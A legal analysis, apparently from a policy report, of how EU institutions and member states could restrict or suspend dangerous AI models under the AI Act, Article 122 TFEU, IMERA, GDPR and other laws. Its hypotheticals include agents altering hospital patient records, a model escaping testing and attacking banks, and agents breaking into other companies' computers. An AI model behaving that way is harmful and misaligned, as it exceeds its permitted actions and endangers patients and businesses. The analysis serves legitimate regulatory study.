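EU law contains older and sometimes stronger powers for products that threaten the public.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Can it order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988), Article 28 | Serious risk to consumers that needs EU-wide action | Commission, normally with a committee of member states | No fixed maximum in the article | Yes, also for a whole category of products |
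| General Food Law (178/2002), Article 53 | Food or feed likely to be a serious risk that member states cannot contain | Commission, with a committee | No fixed maximum; urgent measures need confirmation within 10 working days | Yes |
| Digital Services Act (2022/2065), Article 36 | Extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health | Commission, on a recommendation from national regulators | Three months, with an extension of up to three more | No |

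The Commission can use the product safety power only if three further conditions are met: national authorities differ significantly over how to deal with the risk, no other EU procedure can deal with it quickly enough, and only an EU-wide measure would be effective. In urgent cases, the Commission can make its measure apply immediately and consult the committee afterwards.

The Commission used an earlier version of this power in 2009 against dimethyl fumarate, an anti-mould chemical that had burned people who sat on treated sofas or wore treated shoes. The Commission required member states to ban all consumer products containing more than a tiny amount of it. The old law limited each decision to a year, so the Commission renewed the ban until a permanent chemicals rule replaced it in 2012. The Council might want a similar measure for a group of AI models with the same fault.

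It is doubtful, though, that the Commission could use Article 28 against AI. The regulation protects consumers, so it may not cover a tool for professionals, such as a hospital agent. More specific product laws also take precedence over it. The AI Act's preamble does describe product safety law as a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk, which would help with a product such as a talking toy that encouraged children to hurt themselves. It is less certain whether a model that people use only through a website is a "product".

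The Commission has less discretion under food law than under the AI Act. Article 53 of the food law requires that it "shall immediately" act once the conditions are met, whereas under Article 93 of the AI Act it "may" act. In 2015 the Commission used Article 53 to suspend imports of dried beans from Nigeria because of dangerous pesticide residues, and it later extended the suspension several times. It can suspend imports because a food is dangerous, without finding that a particular importer broke the law. An equivalent power over AI would settle the argument over whether withdrawal requires a breach.

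The DSA's crisis mechanism is the weakest of these powers for restricting AI. It covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can require such a company to assess how its service contributes to the crisis and to take effective measures against this, but the company chooses the measures. A chatbot falls under the mechanism only if the Commission has designated it as a very large search engine or platform, or if it is part of one.

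The DSA's everyday powers have proved more useful for AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X after sexual images produced with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that create fake nude images. Removing a dangerous service from app stores is a practical way to stop it, but does not prevent a company from connecting to a model directly through an API.

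### Models that companies keep to themselves

The clearest gap in these laws is for models that nobody outside the developer uses. The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The preamble also exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, as long as people's rights are not affected.

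Regnier has indicated that the Commission would apply the Act to a model in testing only if it escaped and affected the EU market. Another official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This broad interpretation could lead to legal disputes.

The Act's text gives the Commission only modest support. An agent that breaks into another company's computers affects that company, but its developer has not supplied a model to anyone. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the Commission could cite this, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, not for accidents. The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer later released the same model in Europe, because it could then ask whether the developer had dealt with the risks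 the accident revealed.

The Act even less clearly allows the Commission to order a developer to stop training a model. Withdrawal and recall apply to models that customers already have. The Commission could perhaps justify a pause in training as a way to reduce systemic risk, but it would first have to evaluate the unfinished model, and the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

Article 122 has no such restriction, since its wording is not tied to the market. If a company in Paris ran an unreleased model that kept attacking banks, the Council could in principle order the company to stop. If the company were in California, the Council could realistically threaten only to shut its models out of the European market, which the Commission can already do under the AI Act for models with systemic risk. Article 122 therefore fills this gap in law, but it would add little in practice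 against companies outside the EU.

### Business users, downloaded copies and older models

The Commission's powers over models apply to providers, not customers. This rarely matters for a hosted service, because the provider can cut off every customer at once. It does matter if hospitals run an open-weight model on their own servers, because an order to the developer would not affect those copies.

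National authorities can sometimes act against users, whom the Act calls deployers. From December 2027, a hospital with reason to believe that a high-risk system is dangerous will have to suspend its use. That duty will not apply to the many agents outside the high-risk category. If the failure had severe economic effects, a short Council regulation under Article 122 could directly require hospitals to suspend their use of those agents too.

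The gap is smaller in finance. The EU's 2022 law on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, lets national supervisors, as a last resort, make banks and payment firms suspend their use of a technology service. But the power covers only suppliers that the EU's financial authorities have designated as critical, and the supervisors must follow several steps first. An AI company that has only recently started selling to payment firms may not have been designated.

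The AI Act also has a temporary gap for older models. According to the European Commission, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027 to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Until then, it leaves out open models such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Such models are weaker than the newest ones and anyone can download them, so the Council would have trouble showing that a ban was necessary or effective.

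### Whole classes of models

Under Article 93 the Commission deals with one provider and one model at a time. If ten models shared a faulty component, it would have to send ten requests and have evidence for each. This would be tedious but possible, since the same tests could provide evidence for all ten. The Commission could not do this for models whose providers it did not know about.

Parliament and the Council can ban a whole class of AI systems by law, and have just done so. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban only if producing such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

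That wording solves a problem with a class ban under Article 122, which would treat a carefully secured model like a carelessly secured one. But more than ten months passed between the start of the Grok investigation and the day the ban took effect. If a dangerous class of models were causing damage every day, neither this procedure nor a series of individual requests would be ideal. A short Council regulation would fill that gap, although many unrelated models failing at the same time is the least likely of these scenarios.

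### Speed and refusal

Because the Commission can order an interim measure, speed is a weaker reason to use Article 122 than it first looks, even though it seems the most obvious one. The Council's fastest regulation among the recent examples took nine days, and it needed a proposal from the Commission first. The Commission could order an interim measure by itself in that time.

If the Court finds that interim measures exceed the Commission's powers under the AI Act, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93, with a hearing and perhaps an evaluation. It could shorten both in an emergency, but a careful test of a large model probably takes weeks. A Council regulation would be faster, and its legal basis would not depend on the unresolved question of whether the AI Act allows interim measures.

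The case for Article 122 is stronger if a provider refuses to take its model off the market. If the provider paid the fine and continued its service, the AI Act would give the Commission few powers over the cloud hosts and business users that kept the model running. Under Article 122, the Council could bind those hosts and users directly. However, few large providers would defy the EU so openly.

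### The damage case under the AI Act

In the damage case, the Commission would want to suspend the model on the second or third day. Whether it could do so would depend on identifying an apparent infringement. The agents' failure would not be an infringement by itself, but the provider may have committed one by neglecting to assess how its model behaves when acting on its own, or by failing to report the incident promptly. A provider that cannot explain the fault and whose first repair did not last would struggle to show that it had the risk under control.

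These duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Commission could designate a less powerful model as having systemic risk because of its reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. But designation takes time, and if the model had not yet been designated on the day of the failure, the Commission would have to rely on its broad reading of Article 93, because the remaining duties mainly concern documentation and copyright.

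If the model has systemic risk, the Commission could order the provider to suspend it across the EU or, more mildly, to cut off only hospitals and payment firms. The milder order would work well for the provider's direct customers. But if hospitals bought their agents from a software company, the provider might not know which requests came from a hospital, and a full suspension might be the only order it could carry out quickly.

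The AI Act would therefore probably be enough in the damage case if the provider had made a mistake and then obeyed orders under the Act. Article 122 would be more useful against a provider that had followed every rule and still could not stop its agents, because the Council would have to show economic damage but not fault.

### The warning case under the AI Act

The AI Act suits the warning case much better than Article 122 does, mainly because the Commission can act before there is economic damage. An attack on a power grid would be a systemic risk, and cyber offence is among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. The scientific panel could alert the AI Office, which could ask for the provider's test results and then examine the model.

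If the evaluation confirmed the finding, the Commission could require better safeguards and, if these failed, a restriction or withdrawal. The provider could challenge the result, but it would have to dispute evidence from the Commission's own tests rather than an outside report. The evaluation would also give the Commission the scientific basis that courts have demanded since *Pfizer*.

An interim suspension on the first day would be riskier. The evaluators have shown what the model can do, but not that the provider broke the law. The provider may have tested the same capability, judged its safeguards sufficient and documented its reasons. The Commission would need evidence that this assessment was clearly inadequate, for instance that the evaluators got past the safeguards within an hour using methods that had been public for months. Without such evidence, the model would probably stay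 on the market during the weeks an evaluation takes, and the Council would have no better grounds to suspend it under Article 122.

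## The Council's decision and the powers member states keep

The Commission can act alone against a dangerous AI model under the AI Act. Under Article 122 or IMERA, it needs the votes of national governments in the Council and national authorities to carry out much of what the Council decides. The same voting rules apply to adopting an Article 122 regulation and activating IMERA's modes.

### The Commission's control over the text

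The Council cannot write its own proposal. A simple majority of governments can ask the Commission for one under Article 241 TFEU, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons.

Under Article 293 TFEU, the Council can amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's will only by unanimity. Suppose the Commission proposes to suspend the model in the damage case across the EU, while most governments want to disconnect only hospitals and payment firms. If the Commission accepts the milder version, a qualified majority can adopt it. If the Commission insists on a full suspension, a single government can block the change, and the others must choose between the Commission's text and no regulation.

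The Commission usually gives way on details. It proposed a threshold of €275 per megawatt-hour for the 2022 gas price limit, and the Council adopted €180. The Court of Justice doesn't require the Commission to agree to changes very formally. In 2015, the Council ordered member states to take in asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, under a treaty article on sudden migration. Hungary argued that the Council had changed the proposal without unanimity. The Court rejected this in *Slovakia and Hungary v Council* (C-643/15, 2017), because two commissioners, authorised by their colleagues, had approved the changes. The Commission and the Council could therefore redraft an AI suspension during a single meeting.

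### Counting the votes

A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, and the states in favour must have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Large states cannot block a proposal too easily, because a blocking minority based on population must include at least four states. (Mańko quotes a slightly different blocking rule, which is for votes in which some states don't take part.)

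Suppose the Commission proposes to suspend the model in the warning case. France may worry about setting a precedent for action against its own AI companies, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American ones. Germany has about 18.6% of the EU's population, France 15.2%, Italy 13.1%, the Netherlands 4.0% and Ireland 1.2%. The table shows what would happen if different groups of member states opposed the proposal.

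| States against | States in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | about 53% | Adopted, because only three states oppose it |
| France, Italy, Netherlands, Ireland | 23 | about 66.5% | Adopted |
| Germany, France, Netherlands, Ireland | 23 | about 61% | Blocked |
| The 13 smallest states | 14 | about 90% | Blocked, because fewer than 15 states are in favour |

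Germany, France and Italy together have almost half the EU's population, but they could not block a measure without a fourth member state, even one as small as Malta. A government that wanted to protect an AI provider would thus need allies, and without Germany it would need quite a few.

### The vote against Hungary and Slovakia

The 2025 ban on transfers of Russian central bank assets shows that the Council can bind a state against its will. Fortune (2025) reported that the EU switched from its sanctions procedure, which requires unanimity, so that Hungary and Slovakia could not block the use of the money for Ukraine.

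The EU ambassadors opened a written vote on 11 December, with a deadline the following afternoon, so ministers did not have to meet, according to European Pravda's *Orbán calls vote to ban the return of Russia's frozen assets* (2025). Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, said the vote would do irreparable damage to the Union. Twenty-five states voted in favour and two against, as LaPresse's *Ukraine, EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025) reported. The two opponents, Hungary and Slovakia, have only about 3% of the EU's population between them, so the result was not close.

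Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted in favour despite apparent unease about the method. They reportedly added a statement that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy, according to *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025), an analysis for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies. Even if all four had voted against, the six opponents would have represented about 21% of the EU's population, well short of the more than 35% needed to block the decision.

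Outvoting a government can make it less cooperative later. Kreilinger warns that the decision could cause even more "bad blood" than the 2015 vote on asylum seekers, in which the majority overruled four central and eastern European states. A resentful government can use its veto on other subjects, such as sanctions or the EU's long-term budget. If the Council outvoted Ireland over an American AI model, for example, it would still need Ireland's consent to change EU tax law.

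The transfer ban also needed little cooperation from the states that opposed it, because most of the assets are at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, which voted for the regulation. But an AI suspension would need cooperation from every country where hospitals or companies use the model.

### How long the Council takes

The time from proposal to adoption varies considerably, even when governments agree that a matter is urgent.

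| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Days | Governments that did not vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas savings | 20 July 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 16 | Hungary, Poland |
| Gas price limit | 22 November 2022 | 22 December 2022 | 30 | Hungary; Austria and the Netherlands abstained |
| Ban on transfers of Russian assets | 3 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 9 | Hungary, Slovakia |

The price limit took longest because governments disagreed about whether it would drive gas suppliers away. It did not apply until mid-February 2023, almost two months after its adoption. The count also leaves out the eight weeks between late September, when fifteen governments called for a price cap, and the Commission's proposal.

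The nine days for the asset ban also make the Council look faster than it might be in a new crisis. European leaders had already committed in October to keeping the assets immobilised, as António Costa, the president of the European Council, pointed out after the vote. They had discussed the assets for years and knew where they were. In an AI crisis, governments might spend the first week finding out which hospitals use the model. Nothing in the treaty prevents a proposal on Monday and a written vote on Tuesday, so the Council could still act faster than it did in 2025, but realistically only if the text were drafted before the crisis.

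### What Parliament can do

Parliament has no vote on an Article 122 regulation, and for measures under paragraph 1 the treaty doesn't even require the Council to inform it. Parliament has tried to make up for this in two ways.

The first is budget scrutiny. In a joint declaration of December 2020, Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on a procedure for Article 122 proposals that could have an appreciable effect on the EU budget. According to Mańko, the Commission must estimate the cost, and Parliament or the Council can then ask for talks in a joint committee. The talks may last up to two months, or less in urgent cases. They are meant to produce a shared understanding of the costs, so Parliament cannot use them to block a proposal. The procedure would rarely apply to an AI restriction, because ordering a company to switch off a model costs the EU budget very little. It might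 apply in the dependence case if the EU bought replacement server capacity for hospitals.

Parliament has also changed its rules of procedure. Since July 2024, Rule 138 has required Parliament's president to invite the Commission president to explain the choice of Article 122, preferably before the Commission adopts its proposal. If the Commission president doesn't do so in time, the explanation goes on the draft agenda of Parliament's next session. Parliament's legal affairs committee checks the legal basis and can start the process that leads to a lawsuit, as it did with SAFE. From three months after the regulation enters into force, Parliament's president invites the responsible commissioner to report on whether it is still needed.

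Rule 138 binds Parliament but not the Commission. As Mańko notes, the Court could not annul a Council regulation merely because the Commission had ignored the invitation. Parliament also holds its main sessions only about once a month, so the Council could adopt a regulation before the first debate. The later report would be more useful for an AI suspension, because it would fall about halfway through a six-month term, when members could ask whether the provider had repaired the fault and why the Commission had not yet proposed an ordinary law.

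IMERA gives Parliament a slightly larger role, but Parliament cannot stop an activation. Under Article 6, Parliament must be told as soon as possible about any activation that the Commission proposes or the Council adopts. Its responsible committee can question the Commission after each meeting of the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board, and the Commission must take Parliament's resolutions into account.

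### Proposals for reform

In July 2023, Parliament asked the Commission and the Council to limit their use of Article 122, and asked for the right to propose emergency legislation itself. That November, it adopted a long list of proposed treaty amendments by 291 votes to 274. The amendments would replace Article 122 with an emergency clause under which Parliament and the Council would declare an emergency together. They could then give the Commission extraordinary powers for a limited period, and either institution could withdraw those powers.

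This clause would suit AI better than Article 122 in one respect, because it does not depend on an economic situation. A model that threatened lives without disturbing the economy could count as an emergency. A vote in Parliament would also make a drastic measure easier to defend. But the Commission could receive very broad powers when nobody fully understood the danger, and much would depend on how precisely Parliament and the Council defined those powers.

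The amendments have little chance of becoming law soon. Every member state would have to ratify them, including states that value their vetoes, and the European Council does not appear to have called the convention that would normally prepare them. Kreilinger also asks whether the EU needs a proper framework for emergencies, perhaps one written into the treaties, but does not propose a text.

A smaller reform would not need a treaty change. Parliament, the Council and the Commission could agree that the Commission will always explain an Article 122 proposal to a committee of Parliament before the Council votes, if necessary in a closed meeting on the same day. They could also agree that any regulation restricting a company's business will expire after a few months unless Parliament and the Council replace it with an ordinary law. Neither commitment would delay the first response to an AI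 failure.

### The case for leaving the decision to governments

Council-only action is usually defended as faster, but there are other arguments for it. Governments control the hospitals, police forces and regulators that would carry out an order, so they know what is feasible and will have to answer for the result. They can also exchange intelligence they would be reluctant to show a parliament of 720 members. In the warning case, that could include evidence that an identified group was planning an attack.

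The Council is also under democratic control, and there are substantial safeguards against a reckless order. Its members belong to governments that answer to elected national parliaments. At least 15 of those governments must agree to a measure, and the Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss, must first propose it.

The argument from national parliaments is the weakest part of this defence, because they have so little time. Kreilinger found that only two of them visibly examined the transfer ban in the nine days before its adoption. Finland's parliament formally supported its government's position, and Denmark's reported that it had begun to scrutinise the ban. Voters elsewhere could hold their governments responsible only after the ban was adopted. The Council may also discuss and vote on a non-legislative act behind closed doors, whereas it must meet in public when it votes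 on a law.

The Council can therefore justify acting alone more easily in the first days of a crisis like the damage case than when it extends the measures six months later.

### Why national parliaments cannot object on subsidiarity grounds

National parliaments have a formal right to object to drafts of ordinary EU laws. The Commission sends them each draft, and they have eight weeks to submit a reasoned opinion that it breaches subsidiarity because member states could achieve its aims well enough on their own. Each national parliament has two votes. If the objections amount to at least a third of all votes, the Commission must review the draft, a procedure known as the yellow card. It can keep the text but has to give reasons.

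The yellow card covers only draft legislative acts, and Article 122 measures are not legislative. In *Slovakia and Hungary v Council*, the Court applied the same distinction to the 2015 decision on asylum seekers. The treaty article behind that decision did not refer to a legislative procedure, so the decision was non-legislative whatever its content, and the rules on national parliaments did not apply. For the same reason, the yellow card would not cover an Article 122 regulation that suspended an AI model, even if it affected people as much as an ordinary law would.

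The official texts show the difference. IMERA's preamble records that the draft was sent to the national parliaments, whereas the preamble to the transfer ban records only the Commission's proposal before adoption. But the acts that activate IMERA's modes are not legislative either, so national parliaments cannot use the yellow card procedure against them.

The right to object would be of limited use in an emergency anyway, because the institutions can shorten the eight-week period in urgent cases. In December 2025, the member states' ambassadors decided to depart from the period for a law they wanted to adopt by written procedure, according to a Council of the EU record of their meeting.

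Subsidiarity still applies to Article 122. In the preamble to the transfer ban, the Council states that member states could not have achieved the ban's aims sufficiently by themselves. A government could challenge such a claim in court, and its parliament could press it to do so. The Council could defend an AI suspension well against such a challenge if the model was available everywhere and its failures crossed borders. Its defence would be weaker if the agents had failed in hospitals in only two countries and both governments had already disconnected them.

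### National security

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. IMERA repeats this in Article 2(6) and also preserves states' power to maintain law and order. The AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Court has not read these provisions literally. If it did, a government could avoid almost any EU measure on AI by describing a powerful model as a national security matter. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020), the Court examined French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies store data about their customers' communications, partly to help the security services. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply, but the Court held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by taking a measure to protect national security. EU privacy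 rules applied because the laws required private companies to handle the data. Those rules would not have applied if the state had intercepted the communications itself, without requiring anything from the companies.

The Court also gave national security a fairly narrow meaning. It involves preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures. A serious threat of this kind can justify more intrusive measures than ordinary crime can, but the state must show that the threat is genuine, and judges can review that claim.

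For AI, the judgment suggests a distinction between what a state does itself and what it requires of companies. The EU could hardly stop an intelligence service from running a suspended model on its own servers. But if a government ordered a cloud company to keep the model available to ordinary businesses, it would be regulating a private company in the internal market, and invoking national security would not by itself exempt the order from EU law. EU restrictions would normally apply to hospitals and payment firms too.

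The reservation is more useful to a government that wants to go further than the EU. Such a government doesn't have to wait for anyone before it bars its soldiers and civil servants from using a model. In July 2025, for example, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration after a warning from its cybersecurity agency.

### Enforcement by national authorities

National inspectors would have to enforce a Council regulation, because the EU has no police force that could enter a data centre and shut down servers. National courts would hear many of the disputes. Article 291 TFEU requires member states to take all measures needed to carry out binding EU acts.

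The 2015 decision on asylum seekers shows what can happen when an outvoted government refuses to comply. Hungary and Slovakia lost their case against it in 2017, yet Hungary took in no one under the decision. In April 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law. It rejected the argument that their responsibility for public order and internal security allowed them to disregard the decision altogether. The ruling could not revive the relocation scheme, which had ended two and a half years earlier.

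The Court can act faster through interim orders. In May 2021, it ordered Poland to immediately stop mining lignite at Turów, near the Czech border, while it considered a Czech complaint. Poland kept the mine open, and in September the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. The mine was still operating when the two countries settled the dispute the following February.

A government would find it harder to defy an AI suspension than a mine closure. The provider of a hosted model can cut off users in that state along with everyone else, and the government cannot easily force a foreign company to serve them. The government would have more influence over an order to disconnect hospitals, since it may own them, or if the model ran in data centres on its territory or could be downloaded.

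### National restrictions on AI

Member states can also restrict AI without action by the EU institutions. On 30 March 2023, before the AI Act applied, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models, had not told people enough about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off for Italian users the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of one's data for training.

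The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but the website reportedly remained accessible, and the order had no effect on copies of DeepSeek's models that people had downloaded.

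Both orders were faster than any Council regulation. They show that one national authority can make a large American provider withdraw its product within a day, but has much less influence over a company with no presence in Europe. The Garante issued both orders under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and needed a privacy reason, so neither was a general ban on a dangerous model. It would have such a reason in the damage case, where the agents alter patient records. In the warning case it may have none, because a model can explain how to attack a power grid without misusing anyone's personal data.

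Italy would also find it harder to act alone against OpenAI today. In 2023, OpenAI had no European establishment, so each national authority could deal with it separately. It has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, which normally puts the Irish authority in charge. Another authority can still impose urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, and can ask the board of EU data protection authorities to make them permanent and EU-wide. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, did this in 2023. It banned Meta's advertising based on users' behaviour in Norway in July, and by the end of October the board had decided to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. The EU can therefore already turn a national AI restriction into a European one without the Council, as long as the danger concerns personal data.

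Outside data protection, the AI Act leaves member states less freedom. According to its preamble, they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. They can use the Act's procedure for dangerous systems, but they must leave general-purpose models to the Commission. A national law banning a model would probably conflict with the Act, unless the government had a genuine national security reason.

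Member states still have considerable power as owners and customers. In the damage case, a health ministry could tell its public hospitals to disconnect the agents that afternoon, much as it could tell them to stop using a faulty scanner. If all six affected governments did this and their financial supervisors persuaded the payment firms to follow, the most urgent part of the problem would be resolved before the Council had a proposal. A Council regulation would then be needed mainly for private hospitals, uncooperative companies and countries where the agents had not yet failed.

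### National AI restrictions that IMERA could forbid

If the Council activates IMERA's emergency mode, some previously lawful national restrictions could become illegal. Article 21 lists measures that member states may not introduce in response to the emergency. Four of its prohibitions could affect AI.

| Prohibited national measure | Does it depend on the list of crisis-relevant items? | Possible AI example |
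|---|---|---|
| A measure without a time limit | No | A ban on hospital agents "until further notice" |
| A ban on exports of listed goods or services to other member states | Yes | An order that data centres may serve only domestic customers |
| A restriction on cross-border services that disrupts supply chains or causes shortages of listed items | Yes | A ban on buying AI services from a provider in another member state |
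| Discrimination by nationality or by a company's location | No | A ban that applies only to AI companies based in other member states |

The prohibitions that depend on the list would be most useful in the dependence case. Suppose an American provider leaves Europe and the Council then lists AI services for hospitals as crisis-relevant. A French company is one of the few remaining suppliers and also serves hospitals in Belgium. If France ordered the company to serve French hospitals first and Belgian hospitals lost their access, Article 21 would forbid the order. It could also forbid Belgium from banning the French service in response to the crisis, if the ban made the shortage worse.

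The wording of the list would matter in the damage case. The Council would not intend to protect the faulty model, but a broad entry such as "AI services for hospitals" would include it. A government that then banned the model could cut off a listed service from another member state and cause a shortage. On a literal reading, Article 21 would forbid this ban, even though it protects patients. The Council could avoid this by listing "replacement software" or by excluding the faulty model by name.

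Even without such a mistake, Article 21 would allow many national bans. It covers only measures that respond to the emergency, so a privacy order like the Garante's would probably fall outside it if the authority had begun its investigation for other reasons. It also requires states to refrain from "introducing" restrictions, which suggests that a ban adopted the week before activation could stay in force. Such a ban would still have to satisfy Article 20, which requires national crisis measures to comply with EU law and to end once they are no longer justified.

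Providers outside the EU would also get less protection. Free movement rights mainly belong to EU citizens and to companies established in the EU. A Californian company could rely on them if it serves Europe through an Irish subsidiary. A Chinese company that offers its chatbot directly from China probably could not, so a government could single it out without breaching the rule against discrimination.

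IMERA would not necessarily require a government to notify the Commission of a national AI ban. Article 23 requires governments to communicate emergency measures only if these restrict the free movement of people and no other EU law already requires notification. The Commission might first hear about a ban from the companies affected. Those companies could ask a national court to disregard the ban, since Article 21 applies directly. The government could answer that national security required the ban, and the court would then have to decide whether the threat was serious enough, possibly during the emergency.
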